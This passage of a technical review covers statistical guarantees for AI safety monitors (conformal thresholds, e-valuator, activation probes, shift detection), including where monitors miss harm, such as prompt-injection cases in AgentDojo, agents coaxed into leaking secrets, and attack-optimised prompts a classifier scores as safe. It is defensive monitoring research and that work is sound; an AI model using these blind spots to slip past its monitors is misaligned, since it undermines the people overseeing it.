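Here B is the number of alarms among n sequences when the true rate is R, e is about 2.718, and δ is the accepted chance of error. Each of the two terms is an upper bound on the probability of seeing so few alarms by chance. With one alarm among 99 sequences and a true rate of 5%, the terms are 0.088 and 0.105. The smaller is below 0.1, so the operator can rule out a rate of 5% with 90% confidence. With two alarms, the smaller term is 0.31, which is too large to rule out that rate.

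The table shows how many calibration sequences may trigger an alarm under each method when the target is 5%.

| Harmless calibration sequences | Average control | 90% confidence, Hoeffding–Bentkus | 90% confidence, exact binomial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 0 | no valid threshold | no valid threshold |
| 99 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 199 | 9 | 4 | 5 |

The last column uses the Clopper–Pearson bound, which DeepMind's researchers applied to tool failures. Bates and colleagues recommend this bound whenever the loss is 0 or 1, as with false alarms, so the high-confidence monitor of Schirmer and colleagues is slightly more cautious than it needs to be. Gao's rule uses 59 harmless tasks, the smallest number that can support a 5% target with 95% confidence. Gao notes that statisticians had worked out such minimum sample sizes before language model monitoring began.

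### Accumulating evidence with e-valuator

Comparing each step's score with a single threshold does not combine weak evidence across steps. Suppose each of three steps gets a score that is three times as frequent in harmful sequences as in harmless ones. If the steps are independent within each kind of sequence, the three scores together are 27 times as likely in a harmful sequence as in a harmless one. Yet all three scores may be too low to cross the threshold.

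The rival method, which Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2025) present in *E-valuator*, accumulates this evidence. They want to detect agent runs that will end in a wrong answer. After t steps, they compute

M_t = P(scores so far | the run fails) / P(scores so far | the run succeeds)

In a run that succeeds, the expected value of M stays at 1. By Ville's inequality, which also underlies Bengio and colleagues' bound, M then has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. An operator who stops runs at M = 20 would have a false-alarm rate of at most 5%, no matter how long the runs are.

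In practice, nobody knows the two probabilities, so Sadhuka and colleagues train a logistic regression for each step to estimate the odds of failure from the scores so far, then divide by the odds of failure before any scores. Errors in this estimate can invalidate the limit of 20. Their main version therefore takes a separate set of successful runs, computes the highest M in each, and derives the limit from those values with an exact binomial bound. This applies the high-confidence method to accumulated evidence instead of single scores.

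They also show that a perfectly calibrated score would not control false alarms by itself. Suppose 99% of runs have a 0.5% chance of success and the other 1% have a 50% chance. An operator stops every run whose chance of success is below 1%, hoping to stop only 1% of successful runs. But successful runs from the first group make up 0.495% of all runs, and those from the second make up 0.5%. The operator therefore stops about half of all successful runs.

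### Results on mathematics and harmful text

Schirmer and colleagues compared four methods using the same scores and calibration data. Two used a single threshold, one that controls risk on average and one that controls it with high confidence. The other two were versions of e-valuator, one with the fixed limit from Ville's inequality and one with a calibrated limit.

In the first experiment, the monitors had to detect wrong solutions to problems from MATH, a standard set of mathematics problems. Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 90% of them, and Mistral-7B, an older open model, solved 26%. The scores came from a model trained to judge single steps of a solution. Three monitors stayed within their false-alarm targets, but the e-valuator with the fixed limit exceeded targets of 5% and 10% on Mistral's solutions, presumably because of errors in the estimated ratio. The calibrated e-valuator and the high-confidence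 threshold detected about the same number of wrong solutions, and average control detected somewhat more than the high-confidence threshold. The single thresholds raised alarms about halfway through a solution, much earlier than either e-valuator.

In two further experiments on harmful text, all four monitors kept false alarms under control. The first used FineHarm, which consists of single exchanges. A detector trained on FineHarm's own training data to spot harm token by token provided the scores, and detection rates were close to 100%. The second used Anthropic's red-teaming conversations, in which people try over several turns to make a model misbehave. Llama Guard scored each conversation after every turn, and detection rates stayed below 80%. The calibrated e-valuator detected the most harm in these conversations, while the single thresholds did best on FineHarm. The thresholds were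 again faster.

Their speed may be partly due to how Schirmer and colleagues measured delay, which they averaged only over the harmful sequences that a monitor caught. A monitor that catches difficult cases late therefore gets a longer average delay than one that misses them.

Sadhuka and colleagues had found the opposite in their own tests. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several pieces of information, they set a false-alarm target of 40%. A single high-confidence threshold detected 36% of failed runs, compared with 78% for e-valuator. On MATH, e-valuator also stopped failed runs after 5.5 steps on average, compared with at least 6.8 for the other methods. The single threshold's actual false-alarm rate on HotpotQA was only 12%, which may help explain why it detected so few failures. The rate could be that low if many runs had the same lowest score, so that a slightly different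 threshold would have flagged too many. For some of their agents, the scores were probabilities that a language model wrote out as text, and such a model may use only a few round numbers. A single threshold probably needs a finely graded score to work well.

The quality of the signal mattered more than the choice of method. Running a second model at every step takes a lot of compute, so Schirmer and colleagues also tried a signal that needs almost none. For each step, they used the lowest probability that Mistral had given to any of its own tokens. With a false-alarm target of about 30%, this signal had a detection rate of around 50%, compared with over 90% for the trained model's scores. A monitor that raised alarms at random on 30% of sequences would detect 30%, and the false-alarm guarantee is equally valid for all three.

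### How many alarms are real

In the earlier example with one harmful task in 1,000, a 5% false-alarm rate and an 80% detection rate, only about 1.6% of alarms were real. A person who reviews every alarm would check about 63 for each harmful case found.

The false-alarm rate would have to be about 0.08% for half of the alarms to be real at the same detection rate. Conformal risk control needs roughly 1,250 harmless sequences for that target, and a guarantee with 95% confidence needs about 3,700. The stricter threshold would also miss more harmful sequences, unless the signal separates them very well from harmless ones.

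The operator cannot use the rule above to directly set the share of alarms that are false, because that share depends on the base rate and can rise or fall as the threshold goes up. The false-alarm rate does not depend on the base rate, since the calibration uses only harmless sequences. To estimate how many alarms are real, the operator therefore still has to estimate the base rate and apply Bayes' rule.

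The guarantee is also an average over all harmless cases, so it does not limit false alarms for any one kind of action. If deletions make up 5% of a coding agent's harmless actions, the monitor could flag every harmless deletion and nothing else, and its false-alarm rate would be only 5%.

*Beyond Aggregate Risk* (Rahman, Rahman et al., 2026) reports an extreme case of this in a monitor for tool calls. The monitor was meant to limit how often an attacker's text changes a field of the call, such as the recipient or body of an email, without being stopped. With an overall limit of 10%, the rate across all fields was only 2.9%, but the monitor let through every attacked field that determined where the action went. In general, if a group makes up a share p of all cases, an average limit of ε allows a rate of up to ε/p within that group.

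Rahman and colleagues solve this by setting a separate threshold for each type of field, so each type needs enough examples of its own. Their calibration sets contained at most 22 credentials, such as passwords, which is too few to guarantee any limit below about 4%.

A useless signal can also satisfy the guarantee. If the score is a random number, the calibrated monitor flags 5% of harmless sequences and 5% of harmful ones. The share of its alarms that are real equals the base rate, so the operator would learn just as much by reviewing sequences chosen at random.

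### Limiting missed harm instead

An operator who worries more about missed harm can calibrate on harmful sequences. The rule is the same, except that k now counts the harmful sequences whose scores never cross the threshold, and the operator picks the highest threshold that meets the condition. With 19 harmful sequences and a 5% limit, all 19 must cross the threshold.

Engineers had used this guarantee for warning systems before Schirmer and colleagues applied it to language models. *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction* (Luo, Zhao and colleagues, 2023; first version 2021) tested a system that predicts the paths of nearby cars and warns the driver if one will come too close. With only 50 to 70 dangerous examples from one driving dataset, the share of missed dangers stayed within the guaranteed limit, and fewer than 1% of safe situations caused a warning. In a second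 test, on a robot that picks up objects, the limit was 5%, and the system missed 5% of failed grasps and gave false warnings for 11% of successful ones.

They then replaced the robot's predictions with random numbers. The share of missed failures still stayed within the limit, but the system warned about 90% to 95% of successful grasps. Random scores don't distinguish failures from successes, so catching 95% of failures requires flagging about 95% of all grasps. When the signal is poor, limiting false alarms makes the monitor miss most of the harm, and limiting missed harm makes the alarm go off almost every time.

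Having few harmful examples has a similar effect. Luo and colleagues prove that with T harmful examples and a limit of ε, any rule based only on the order of the scores must flag at least 1 − (T + 1)ε of harmless cases. This means flagging at least half of harmless cases with nine examples and a 5% limit, or with 49 examples and a 1% limit. This is a serious obstacle for the rarest kinds of harm, for which developers may have only a handful of real cases.

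Luo and colleagues also point out that the guarantee means something different for a driver than for a company with many cars. Few drivers face more than one collision, so a 5% chance of a missed warning describes their risk well. For the company, misses in different cars may be correlated, and many could occur at once. An AI developer with millions of users is in the same position as the company.

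On MATH, the single thresholds of Schirmer and colleagues kept missed errors below the chosen limits, but they caused many false alarms when the limit was strict. There were more false alarms for Claude Haiku 4.5 than for Mistral. Schirmer and colleagues write that e-valuator cannot guarantee a limit on missed errors, but Sadhuka and colleagues explain that it can if the two hypotheses are swapped. The monitor would then collect evidence that a run is going well and flag every run for which it does not find enough.

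### How many replies until an unsafe one

A monitor can also rate a prompt before the model answers it. As with ProbGuard, small risks are hard to estimate, because a few sampled replies will usually all be safe. *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (Davidov, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) therefore estimates how many replies a model can give to a prompt before the first unsafe one. If every reply independently has a 0.1% chance of being unsafe, the first 105 replies are all safe with a probability of 90%, so 106 is a correct lower bound, at the 90% level, on the position of the first unsafe reply.

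A trained model predicts this bound from the prompt alone. The ideal way to calibrate its predictions is to sample replies to many other prompts until each prompt produces an unsafe reply, but this could take millions of replies per prompt. Davidov and colleagues instead sample up to a preset number of replies for a random selection of prompts. They correct for the selection with weights, so a prompt with a one-in-four chance of selection counts four times. The method does not require the replies to a prompt to be independent, which matters if a user keeps rephrasing a request after each refusal.

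The test used Llama 3.2 1B, a small model, to generate about 30 million completions of about 99,000 half-sentences from a dataset on toxic language. A classifier decided which completions were toxic. The calibrated bounds held for close to 90% of test prompts at every sampling budget, while the uncalibrated ones were lower than necessary. The theorem's guarantee is lower, at most 87% with 90% confidence for the roughly 20,000 calibration prompts used in this test.

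The 90% is again an average, here over prompts. Davidov and colleagues warn that it may not hold within a group of prompts selected for their especially high or low bounds. An operator would probably want to select prompts this way, for example by letting those with a bound above 1,000 skip further checks.

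## Guaranteed false-alarm rates tested on AI agents

A calibrated threshold keeps false alarms below its limit only if the calibration cases are independent of one another and resemble the cases that follow. In October 2026, Gao tested how useful such thresholds are for activation probes in four settings, two of which involved AI agents. No monitor met the goal of detecting at least 80% of harmful cases at false-alarm limits of both 5% and 10%, although most ranked the cases well.

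### What the probes predict

The simplest of these probes multiplies each activation in one layer of a model by a weight learned from labelled cases, then adds up the results. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) points out that the monitored model computes the activations anyway, so the only extra computation is running the probe.

The first setting, Models Under Pressure, comes from McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*. The probe must recognise requests that could lead to significant harm, such as those for medical advice. In the second setting, which Gao calls LASR, the probe predicts whether a small Llama model will refuse a request, before the model writes anything.

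The third is *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which tests agents against prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in data that the agent reads. Each case pairs a user's task, such as counting the day's appointments, with an attacker's goal, such as obtaining a security code. The probe reads the activations just after the agent has received the attacker's text and predicts whether the agent will carry out the attacker's goal.

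The last setting uses browser tasks from *ST-WebAgentBench* (Levy, Wiesel and colleagues, 2024). Gao used only tasks in SuiteCRM, an open-source program for managing customer records. Before each action, the probe predicts whether the agent will fail at its task.

Only the AgentDojo probe predicts a harmful action by an agent. The same statistical method applies to all four events, so in the other three a refusal or a failed task takes the place of a harmful case.

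### Certifying a threshold

The operator scores m independent harmless cases, sorts the scores from highest to lowest, and raises an alarm for any new case that scores above the r-th highest. For a false-alarm limit α, this threshold is too low only if fewer than r of the m calibration cases scored in the top share α of all harmless cases. By the same binomial sum as in the Clopper–Pearson bound, the chance of this is at most

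Σ C(m, i) αⁱ (1 − α)ᵐ⁻ⁱ, summed over i from 0 to r − 1

Gao uses the largest r for which the sum is at most 5%. With 100 harmless cases and a 5% limit, the sum is 3.7% for r = 2 and 11.8% for r = 3, so the threshold is the second-highest score.

The most cautious choice is r = 1, as in the rule with 59 tasks described earlier. Only one term of the sum remains, and the condition becomes

(1 − α)ᵐ ≤ 0.05, or m ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − α)

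For a 5% limit, the right-hand side is 58.4, so 59 harmless cases are needed. For a 10% limit, it is 28.4, so 29 are enough.

| False-alarm limit | Harmless cases needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.05% | 5,990 |

The last row corresponds to the share of production traffic that Anthropic's system flags, according to *Constitutional Classifiers++*. A company with a popular chatbot can easily collect 5,990 harmless conversations, but the developer of a specialised agent may struggle to find 59 independent tasks.

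If there are fewer cases than the minimum, no threshold qualifies and Gao's monitor abstains, meaning it never raises an alarm. Sadhuka and colleagues' method does the same by setting an infinite threshold. A monitor that abstains has a false-alarm rate of zero, which an operator could easily mistake for a good result.

According to *Probabilistic risk bounds for the characterization of radiological contamination* (2017), the German nuclear safety institute introduced the formula behind these minimum sample sizes to nuclear engineering in the early 1990s. Tong, Feng and Li applied the formula to classifiers in general in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) classification algorithms and NP receiver operating characteristics (NP-ROC)* (2016). To show what happens without it, they simulated 1,000 datasets and, in each, chose the lowest threshold that at most 5% of the harmless examples exceeded. The true false-alarm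 rate was above 5% in about half of the datasets.

The certified threshold avoids this by usually being stricter than necessary. Hallee and Metzroth (2017), in *Evaluation of Wilks’ One-sided Non-parametric Formula Against Analytical Parametric Methods*, warn that a limit from only 59 computer runs tends to lie well above the value it is meant to bound. For a monitor, a new harmless case has a 1 in 60 chance of scoring higher than all 59 calibration cases, so the average false-alarm rate is 1.7% instead of 5%.

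Leaving part of the false-alarm allowance unused reduces detections. In the simulation by Tong and colleagues, harmless and harmful scores follow two bell curves whose centres are two standard deviations apart. A threshold with a 5% false-alarm rate would detect 64% of the harmful cases, but one with a 1.7% rate would detect only 45%.

### What counts as one case

An operator with too few harmless tasks can run each one repeatedly, but repeats add less calibration data than new tasks would, because attempts at one task share the same instructions and documents and tend to get similar scores. In the extreme case, where every attempt at a task gets the same score, ten attempts at each of six tasks give only six independent scores. The chance that all six fall outside the top 5% is 0.95⁶, or 74%, so the operator would have 26% confidence in the threshold instead of the 95% that sixty independent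 scores would give.

Gao ran the agent ten times on each AgentDojo case, because its behaviour varies at random, and gave each case the highest score among its safe attempts. The calibration data contained 670 scored attempts, but the rule uses only the 100 cases with at least one safe attempt.

The meaning of a false-alarm rate also depends on the unit, as in the earlier example of ten-action tasks. If each opportunity has a 5% chance of a false alarm and alarms are independent, a task with n opportunities has a 1 − 0.95ⁿ chance of at least one false alarm.

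| Opportunities per task | Harmless tasks with a false alarm |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% |
| 5 | 22.6% |
| 10 | 40.1% |
| 20 | 64.2% |

If a task has ten independent opportunities for a false alarm, the false-alarm rate per opportunity would have to be about 0.5% to keep the rate per task at 5%. Without assuming independence, if the rate per opportunity is 5%, the rate per task could be anywhere from 5% to 50%.

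False alarms on real agents can accumulate almost as fast as if they were independent. In *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (Raghav, 2026), one agent pressed another for up to 20 rounds to reveal a secret, such as an access token. Before each of the second agent's outputs, a probe on its activations scored the risk that the output would contain the secret. On the open model Qwen3-32B, the probe had an AUROC of 0.98, and a threshold that flagged about 5% of harmless outputs caught 82% of the leaks. But 59% of the conversations without a leak contained at least one false alarm. These conversations had a median of 23 scored outputs, so if false alarms had been independent, about 69% of the conversations would have contained one.

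Raghav then chose a stricter threshold, which flagged only about one in 20 of the harmless conversations and stopped 26% of the leaks. The 82% figure is relevant if each alarm sends a single output to a reviewer, and the 26% figure is relevant if an alarm shuts the agent down.

False alarms also build up when language models check an argument one step at a time and reject it if any step looks wrong. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026), the false-alarm rate for whole arguments ranged from 3% for Claude Fable 5 to 82% for DeepSeek V4 Flash.

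On AgentDojo, a monitor that used only the visible text detected 5 of 14 harmful cases at the 5% limit with one attempt per case, but only 2 of 38 with ten attempts. The highest of ten harmless scores is usually higher than a single score, which raises the threshold. Before calibrating a monitor, an operator therefore has to decide how many times the agent may retry a task.

### Results in the four settings

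In each setting, Gao compared a monitor based on the visible text, a probe, and a joint monitor that combines the two. The false-alarm rates in the table were measured on test data after calibration.

| Setting and monitor | AUROC | False alarms, 5% limit | Detected, 5% limit | False alarms, 10% limit | Detected, 10% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models Under Pressure, probe | 0.945 | 1.0% | 50% | 2.0% | 65% |
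| Models Under Pressure, joint | 0.957 | 0.7% | 64% | 2.3% | 74% |
| LASR, probe | 0.934 | 1.8% | 72% | 8.7% | 78% |
| LASR, joint | 0.935 | 2.4% | 72% | 9.1% | 78% |
| AgentDojo, probe on the last token | 0.803 | 0% | 5% | 18.7% | 53% |
| AgentDojo, joint | 0.799 | 0% | 3% | 20.0% | 58% |
| AgentDojo, probe on the average of all tokens | 0.922 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 11% |
| ST-WebAgentBench, probe | 0.874 | abstained | abstained | abstained | abstained |

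The AUROC of 0.922 refers to single attempts, while the other AgentDojo figures refer to whole cases.

Adding the probes improved detection in the first two settings. At the 5% limit, the joint monitors detected 64% of the high-stakes requests, compared with 38% for text alone, and 72% of the refusals, compared with 61%. On AgentDojo, adding the probe did not improve on text alone.

### Too few harmless cases

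In the browser setting, the calibration data contained successful runs from only 23 independent task templates. With the highest of 23 scores as the alarm threshold, the lowest false-alarm limit that can be guaranteed at 95% confidence is 12.2%. That threshold would have been enough for a 10% limit at 91% confidence, but Gao had fixed the confidence level at 95% in advance. Scoring more steps of the same tasks would not have helped, because it would not have added independent templates. The test runs alone produced 2,237 scored steps, but these came from only 28 templates with successful runs.

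Exact statistics prevent the operator from using an unsupported threshold and show how much more data is needed, in this case six more templates for the 10% limit and 36 more for the 5% limit. *Certified by Abstention* (2026) describes a similar minimum for monitors that check chains of reasoning. With a calibration set of 74 problems, certifying one model's accepted answers would require the 58 top-scoring answers to all be correct. This was unlikely because the monitor's scores were only slightly better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones.

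A shortage of cases also explains part of the result for Models Under Pressure. With only 69 harmless cases in the calibration set, the 5% limit required the highest score as the threshold. The joint monitor's actual false-alarm rate was then only 0.7%, and it detected 64% of high-stakes requests. At the 10% limit, the threshold was the third-highest score, and the monitor detected 74% with a false-alarm rate of 2.3%, still below 5%. A threshold with an actual false-alarm rate of 5% would therefore have detected at least 74%.

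### Harmful cases below the highest harmless scores

LASR had 372 harmless cases, so calibration used more of the false-alarm allowance. Gao also tried setting the probe's threshold at a nominal 5% with no safety margin, but detection rose only from 72% to 75%. Most of the missed refusals scored below the top 5% of the other requests, which more calibration data cannot change.

AUROC can be high despite this problem because it averages over the whole ranking, while an alarm depends only on the top. Suppose every harmful case scores above 95% of the harmless cases but below the remaining 5%. The AUROC is then 0.95, but a threshold with a 5% false-alarm rate detects nothing. In the simulation by Tong and colleagues, the two bell curves have an AUROC of 0.92 and a detection rate of 64% at the same false-alarm rate. On AgentDojo, the probe with an AUROC of 0.922 detected none of the 38 harmful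 cases. If the cases are independent, its true detection rate is below 7.6% with 95% confidence.

McKenzie and colleagues found a similar gap a year earlier. Their best probe had an average AUROC above 0.95 on development data, but it detected only 43% of high-stakes requests at a false-alarm rate of 1%.

Developers can train a probe specifically for low false-alarm rates. When Gao trained the LASR probe to separate cases at false-alarm rates up to 10%, its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but it detected 81% of refusals at the 10% limit instead of 78%, with fewer false alarms. A version trained for the 5% limit detected only 57%, compared with 72% for the original. Both experiments used test data that Gao had already examined, so they show only that AUROC and detection can move in opposite directions. Developers can use exact statistics to measure how much harm a threshold catches, but they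 need a better score to catch more at the same false-alarm rate.

### Harmless cases that no longer look the same

For AgentDojo's 10% limit, the threshold was the fifth-highest of 100 harmless scores, which should have kept the false-alarm rate below 8.9% with 95% confidence. On the test data, the probe on the last token raised an alarm in 14 of 75 cases with a safe attempt, or 18.7%. The text monitor and the joint monitor each raised one in 15 of the 75. If the cases were independent and came from the same distribution, 14 or more alarms would occur only 0.17% of the time. Gao concludes that the calibration and test cases differed. Both sets used the same agent and the same four applications, but the users' tasks were different.

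Another possible explanation is that the calibration set had too little variety. Debenedetti and colleagues built the cases by combining each user task with every attacker's goal in the same application, so a single user task can appear in five to nine cases. The 119 cases that Gao set aside for calibration probably contained only about 20 different user tasks. If the score depends mainly on the user task, 100 calibration cases are worth little more than 20 independent ones, which is too few even for a 10% limit. The 0.17% figure also assumes independence, so it cannot be used to tell whether the population changed or the calibration set had too little variety. Collecting more user tasks would add variety but would not necessarily solve the problem of a changed population.

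Raghav found that a threshold chosen to flag 5% of harmless conversations in a probe's training data flagged 29% of new ones. Probes tend to separate their training examples better than new ones, so operators need to calibrate the threshold on cases the probe wasn't trained on. Live traffic can also change. For example, an agent's history gets longer as it works, and Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short inputs do not work reliably on long ones.

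The certificate cannot prevent this kind of failure. A test like the one that gave 0.17% can reveal it, but only once somebody has labelled enough new cases. (The next section covers methods for detecting and correcting such changes.)

### How far the results reach

Gao planned the AgentDojo and browser tests in advance, and both used a single small model, Qwen2.5-7B, with probes on one layer. Probes on a larger model might separate harmful actions from harmless ones better. The AgentDojo test covered only one kind of attack, and no attacker adapted to the monitor. It included 38 harmful cases, fewer than the required 40, so Gao labels its support insufficient. Two more cases would hardly matter, because the detection rates at the 5% limit were so low.

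The other two analyses were retrospective, and 207 of the 969 LASR test requests also appeared in the training data. Excluding those requests barely changed the joint monitor's detection rate at the 5% limit, which was 71% without them.

Gao chose the 80% detection target, and the study did not measure the work of reviewing alarms or the disruption from interrupting agents. Both could be large. *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* (2026) found that between 39% and 58% of the alarms from common agent monitors concerned safe trajectories. A monitor that detects 64% of high-stakes requests with 0.7% false alarms may be worth using, depending on how much work and disruption each alarm causes and how much harm each detection prevents.

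## Conformal guarantees when the traffic changes

Gao could measure the mismatch on AgentDojo because the test cases had labels. In live traffic, true labels usually arrive late or never. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, gives the example of a classifier whose accuracy falls from 95% to 80%. The drop triggers no error message, so the operator may learn of it only from an offline evaluation days or weeks later. Leong tested two remedies that need no new labels: an alarm for changes in the classifier's scores, and a correction to the conformal threshold after the alarm goes off.

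### Comparing recent scores with old ones

The detector stores a set of scores from normal traffic and never updates it. It compares this reference with the most recent 100 or 200 scores by the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic,

D = max over s of |F_recent(s) − F_reference(s)|

where F(s) is the share of scores at or below s. If 95% of the reference scores but only 65% of the recent ones are at or below 0.1, D is at least 0.3. To set the alarm limit, Leong ran the detector on 50 streams of harmless prompts, recorded the highest D in each, and took the 97th percentile of these values.

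The experiment covered four classifiers: Llama Guard 3, ShieldGemma, and two small ones, DeBERTa and Text-Moderation, which share an architecture. Each run streamed 500 harmless prompts, then 300 prompts of one other kind: rephrased harmful prompts, harmful prompts in a mixture of languages, harmful passages inside long texts, public jailbreak prompts, or prompts with a suffix optimised by an attack program. With 20 random seeds and two window sizes, there were 800 runs.

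The alarm eventually went off in all 800 runs. Leong counts a run as a detection only if the alarm came after the change and a matching stream of harmless prompts set off no alarm. The detector met both conditions in 694 runs, or 86.8%. The mean delay was about 40 prompts with the 100-score window and 46 with the 200-score window. It ranged from 24 prompts for DeBERTa on public jailbreaks to 94 for Llama Guard on mixed languages.

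The delay follows from the alarm limit, which was 0.292 in one of the tests with DeBERTa. If every new prompt scores above nearly all the reference scores, 30 of them in a window of 100 raise D to about 0.3. The limit also means that the detector needs a large change to raise an alarm. In a simulation where only some of the later prompts were of the new kind, their share had to reach 20% before the detector caught the change in 80% of streams. CUSUM, a method that adds up small deviations over time, did this with a share of 4% but needed about 930 prompts. Both methods would probably miss an attack that appears in one request in 1,000.

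The share of 500-prompt harmless streams that set off a false alarm ranged from 2.0% for Text-Moderation to 9.5% for DeBERTa. A service with a million requests a day handles 2,000 such streams, so even a 2% rate would mean about 40 false alarms a day. The harmless prompts also came from a single dataset. When Leong added general conversations, code and creative writing, DeBERTa's false-alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Resetting the limit on the mixed traffic lowered it to 2.6%. The statistic responds to any change in the scores, including one caused by a harmless change in what people use the system for.

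### What an alarm means

Leong constructed the changes by placing mostly harmful prompts after harmless ones. A good classifier should give the harmful prompts higher scores, and this alone raises D. The 86.8% therefore measures how reliably the detector picks up a different mix of scores, and is not evidence that the classifier had become less accurate. The detector also raised alarms on the long texts, even though the test program cut every text to 1,000 characters, which removed the harmful passage from most of them. It did so because the harmless text around the passage was unusual.

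D may not change when a classifier fails by giving harmful prompts the same low scores as harmless ones. Leong streamed 22 prompts that an attack program had optimised until DeBERTa scored them as safe, and DeBERTa's detector missed the change in 38 of 40 runs. The small number of prompts partly explains these misses, since Llama Guard's detector caught the change in only 14 of 40 runs even though Llama Guard scored most of the prompts as unsafe.

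### Reweighting the calibration cases

Once an operator knows that the traffic has changed, the old calibration cases may still be useful. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, give each one a weight:

w(x) = probability of x in the new traffic / probability of x in the old traffic

Suppose an operator has 100 harmless calibration cases, of which 80 are chats and 20 are coding tasks, and wants a false-alarm rate of at most 10%. The ordinary conformal rule sets the threshold so that nine of the 100 cases score above it. If coding tasks tend to score higher, seven of the nine might be coding tasks, so the monitor flags 35% of harmless coding tasks and 2.5% of harmless chats. If coding tasks then grow to 80% of the traffic, the false-alarm rate rises to 0.8 × 35% + 0.2 × 2.5% = 28.5%.

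Coding tasks are now four times as common as before, so each gets a weight of 4. Chats get a weight of 0.25. (*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* also uses two groups to illustrate the method.) The rule for the threshold becomes

(weight of calibration cases above the threshold + weight of the new case) / (weight of all calibration cases + weight of the new case) ≤ ε

The calibration cases have a total weight of 100. When the new case is a coding task, one calibration coding task above the threshold gives (4 + 4)/104, or 7.7%, which the rule allows. Two would give 11.5%, so the threshold has to rise until at most one of the 20 calibration coding tasks exceeds it.

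The correction makes the threshold more variable, because it now depends mostly on the 20 coding tasks. A common estimate of the effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², falls from 100 to about 31. Tibshirani and colleagues observed the same effect on measurements of aircraft-wing noise. After a change in the inputs, ordinary prediction intervals with a 90% target contained the true value 82.2% of the time and weighted ones 90.8%, but the coverage of the weighted intervals varied more from trial to trial.

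The guarantee holds only if a given input is as likely to be harmful as before and everything in the new traffic could also have occurred in the old. The operator must also know the weights or estimate them accurately, but estimating them requires only unlabelled cases from the new traffic. Unlike the base-rate correction described earlier, this method allows the mix of inputs to change in any way, but it doesn't help if the same words now mean something else.

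### Weights that carry no information

Nobody can write down the probability of each prompt in real text, so the usual substitute is a second classifier that learns to distinguish old cases from new ones. If it trains on equal numbers of each and gives a coding task an 80% chance of being new, the odds are 4 to 1, so the task gets a weight of 4.

This fails when the second classifier separates the two groups perfectly. It gives every calibration case almost no chance of being new, so all the weights are close to zero. Leong, like many practitioners, limited the weights to between 0.1 and 10 to keep them stable. Every calibration case therefore got a weight of 0.1, as if they had not been reweighted. The effective sample size of 300 out of 300 was a sign of this failure, although it looks ideal.

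It happened for three of the four classifiers. Leong used prediction sets, which contain "harmful", "harmless", both or neither, and measured coverage, the share of cases whose true label is in the set. The target was 90%. These are the results for public jailbreak prompts:

| Classifier | Coverage before the change | After, unweighted | After, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 91% | 82.5% | 98.5% |
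| Text-Moderation | 88% | 79% | 81% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 89% | 54% | 56% |
| ShieldGemma | 91.5% | 69% | 76.5% |

Only DeBERTa's weights were informative. The small gains of the others came at least partly from Leong's choice to fix the new case's weight at 1. The 300 calibration cases together weighed only 30, so this made the threshold slightly more cautious. The fixed weight also hid the failure. Under Tibshirani and colleagues' rule, the new case would have had its own weight, which is 10 if the separation is perfect. The calibration cases would then have held 30/40 of the total weight, too little for 90% coverage, so every set would have contained both labels and an operator would have noticed.

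Perfect separation can mean that the new traffic has nothing in common with the old, in which case only new labels help. It can also result from having too many dimensions. The second classifier learned from the activations for only a few hundred prompts, and Llama Guard's activations are 4,096 numbers per prompt. With so many more numbers than prompts, a linear rule can separate almost any two groups. Leong confirmed this for Text-Moderation by splitting unchanged traffic at random. The second classifier was right on 94% of its training cases but hardly better than chance on others, and 30% of the weights fell to the minimum.

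The remedy was principal component analysis, which replaces the activations with the few combinations of them that vary most. With 32 combinations, coverage on public jailbreaks rose by 33 points for Llama Guard, to 88.5%, and by 20.5 points for ShieldGemma, to 89.5%. With 128, the weights of both collapsed again. Ordinary weighting alone had already raised ShieldGemma's coverage by 7.5 points, so principal component analysis appears to account for about 13 of the 20.5.

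These gains are weaker evidence than they seem. All the calibration cases were harmless and all the later ones harmful, so the test did not meet the conditions of the theorem. Leong also did not measure how often the monitor's prediction sets contained both labels. Such a set is always correct, so some of the extra coverage may come from the monitor producing more of them.

### Adjusting the threshold after each error

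Online conformal methods drop the assumption about how the traffic changes and learn from their errors instead. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, keep a working error level a, which starts at the target α. After each case, they update it:

new a = a + γ × (α − error)

Here the error is 1 if the prediction set misses the true label and 0 otherwise, and γ is a small step, 0.005 in the paper's experiments. With a target error rate of 10%, an error lowers the level by 0.45 percentage points, which makes the next sets larger, and a correct set raises it by 0.05 points. These changes cancel out when one case in ten is an error.

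The long-run error rate therefore approaches the target for any sequence of cases. If the level falls below zero, the sets contain every label, so there are no further errors until the level rises again. With these settings, the observed error rate after T cases differs from 10% by at most 181/T, which is 18 percentage points after 1,000 cases and one point after about 18,000. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) extends the method to adapt to the size of the changes.

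The guarantee covers only the average error rate over time. A method that returned both labels for nine of every ten cases and neither for the tenth would also have an error rate of exactly 10%. And if one case in 100 is harmful, a method could miss every harmful case and still have an overall error rate of 1%.

The update also requires knowing, after every case, whether the set was right. *Online Conformal Prediction with Adversarial Semi-bandit Feedback via Regret Minimization* (2026) studies a weaker condition, in which the true label becomes known only if the set contains it. Most operators of safety monitors lack even this feedback, because nobody checks the cases that the monitor lets through.

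### Labels only for escalated cases

Statisticians call this problem selective labels. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) describes it for bail decisions, where nobody can observe whether a detained defendant would have committed another crime if released. A safety monitor's labels come from the cases it escalates.

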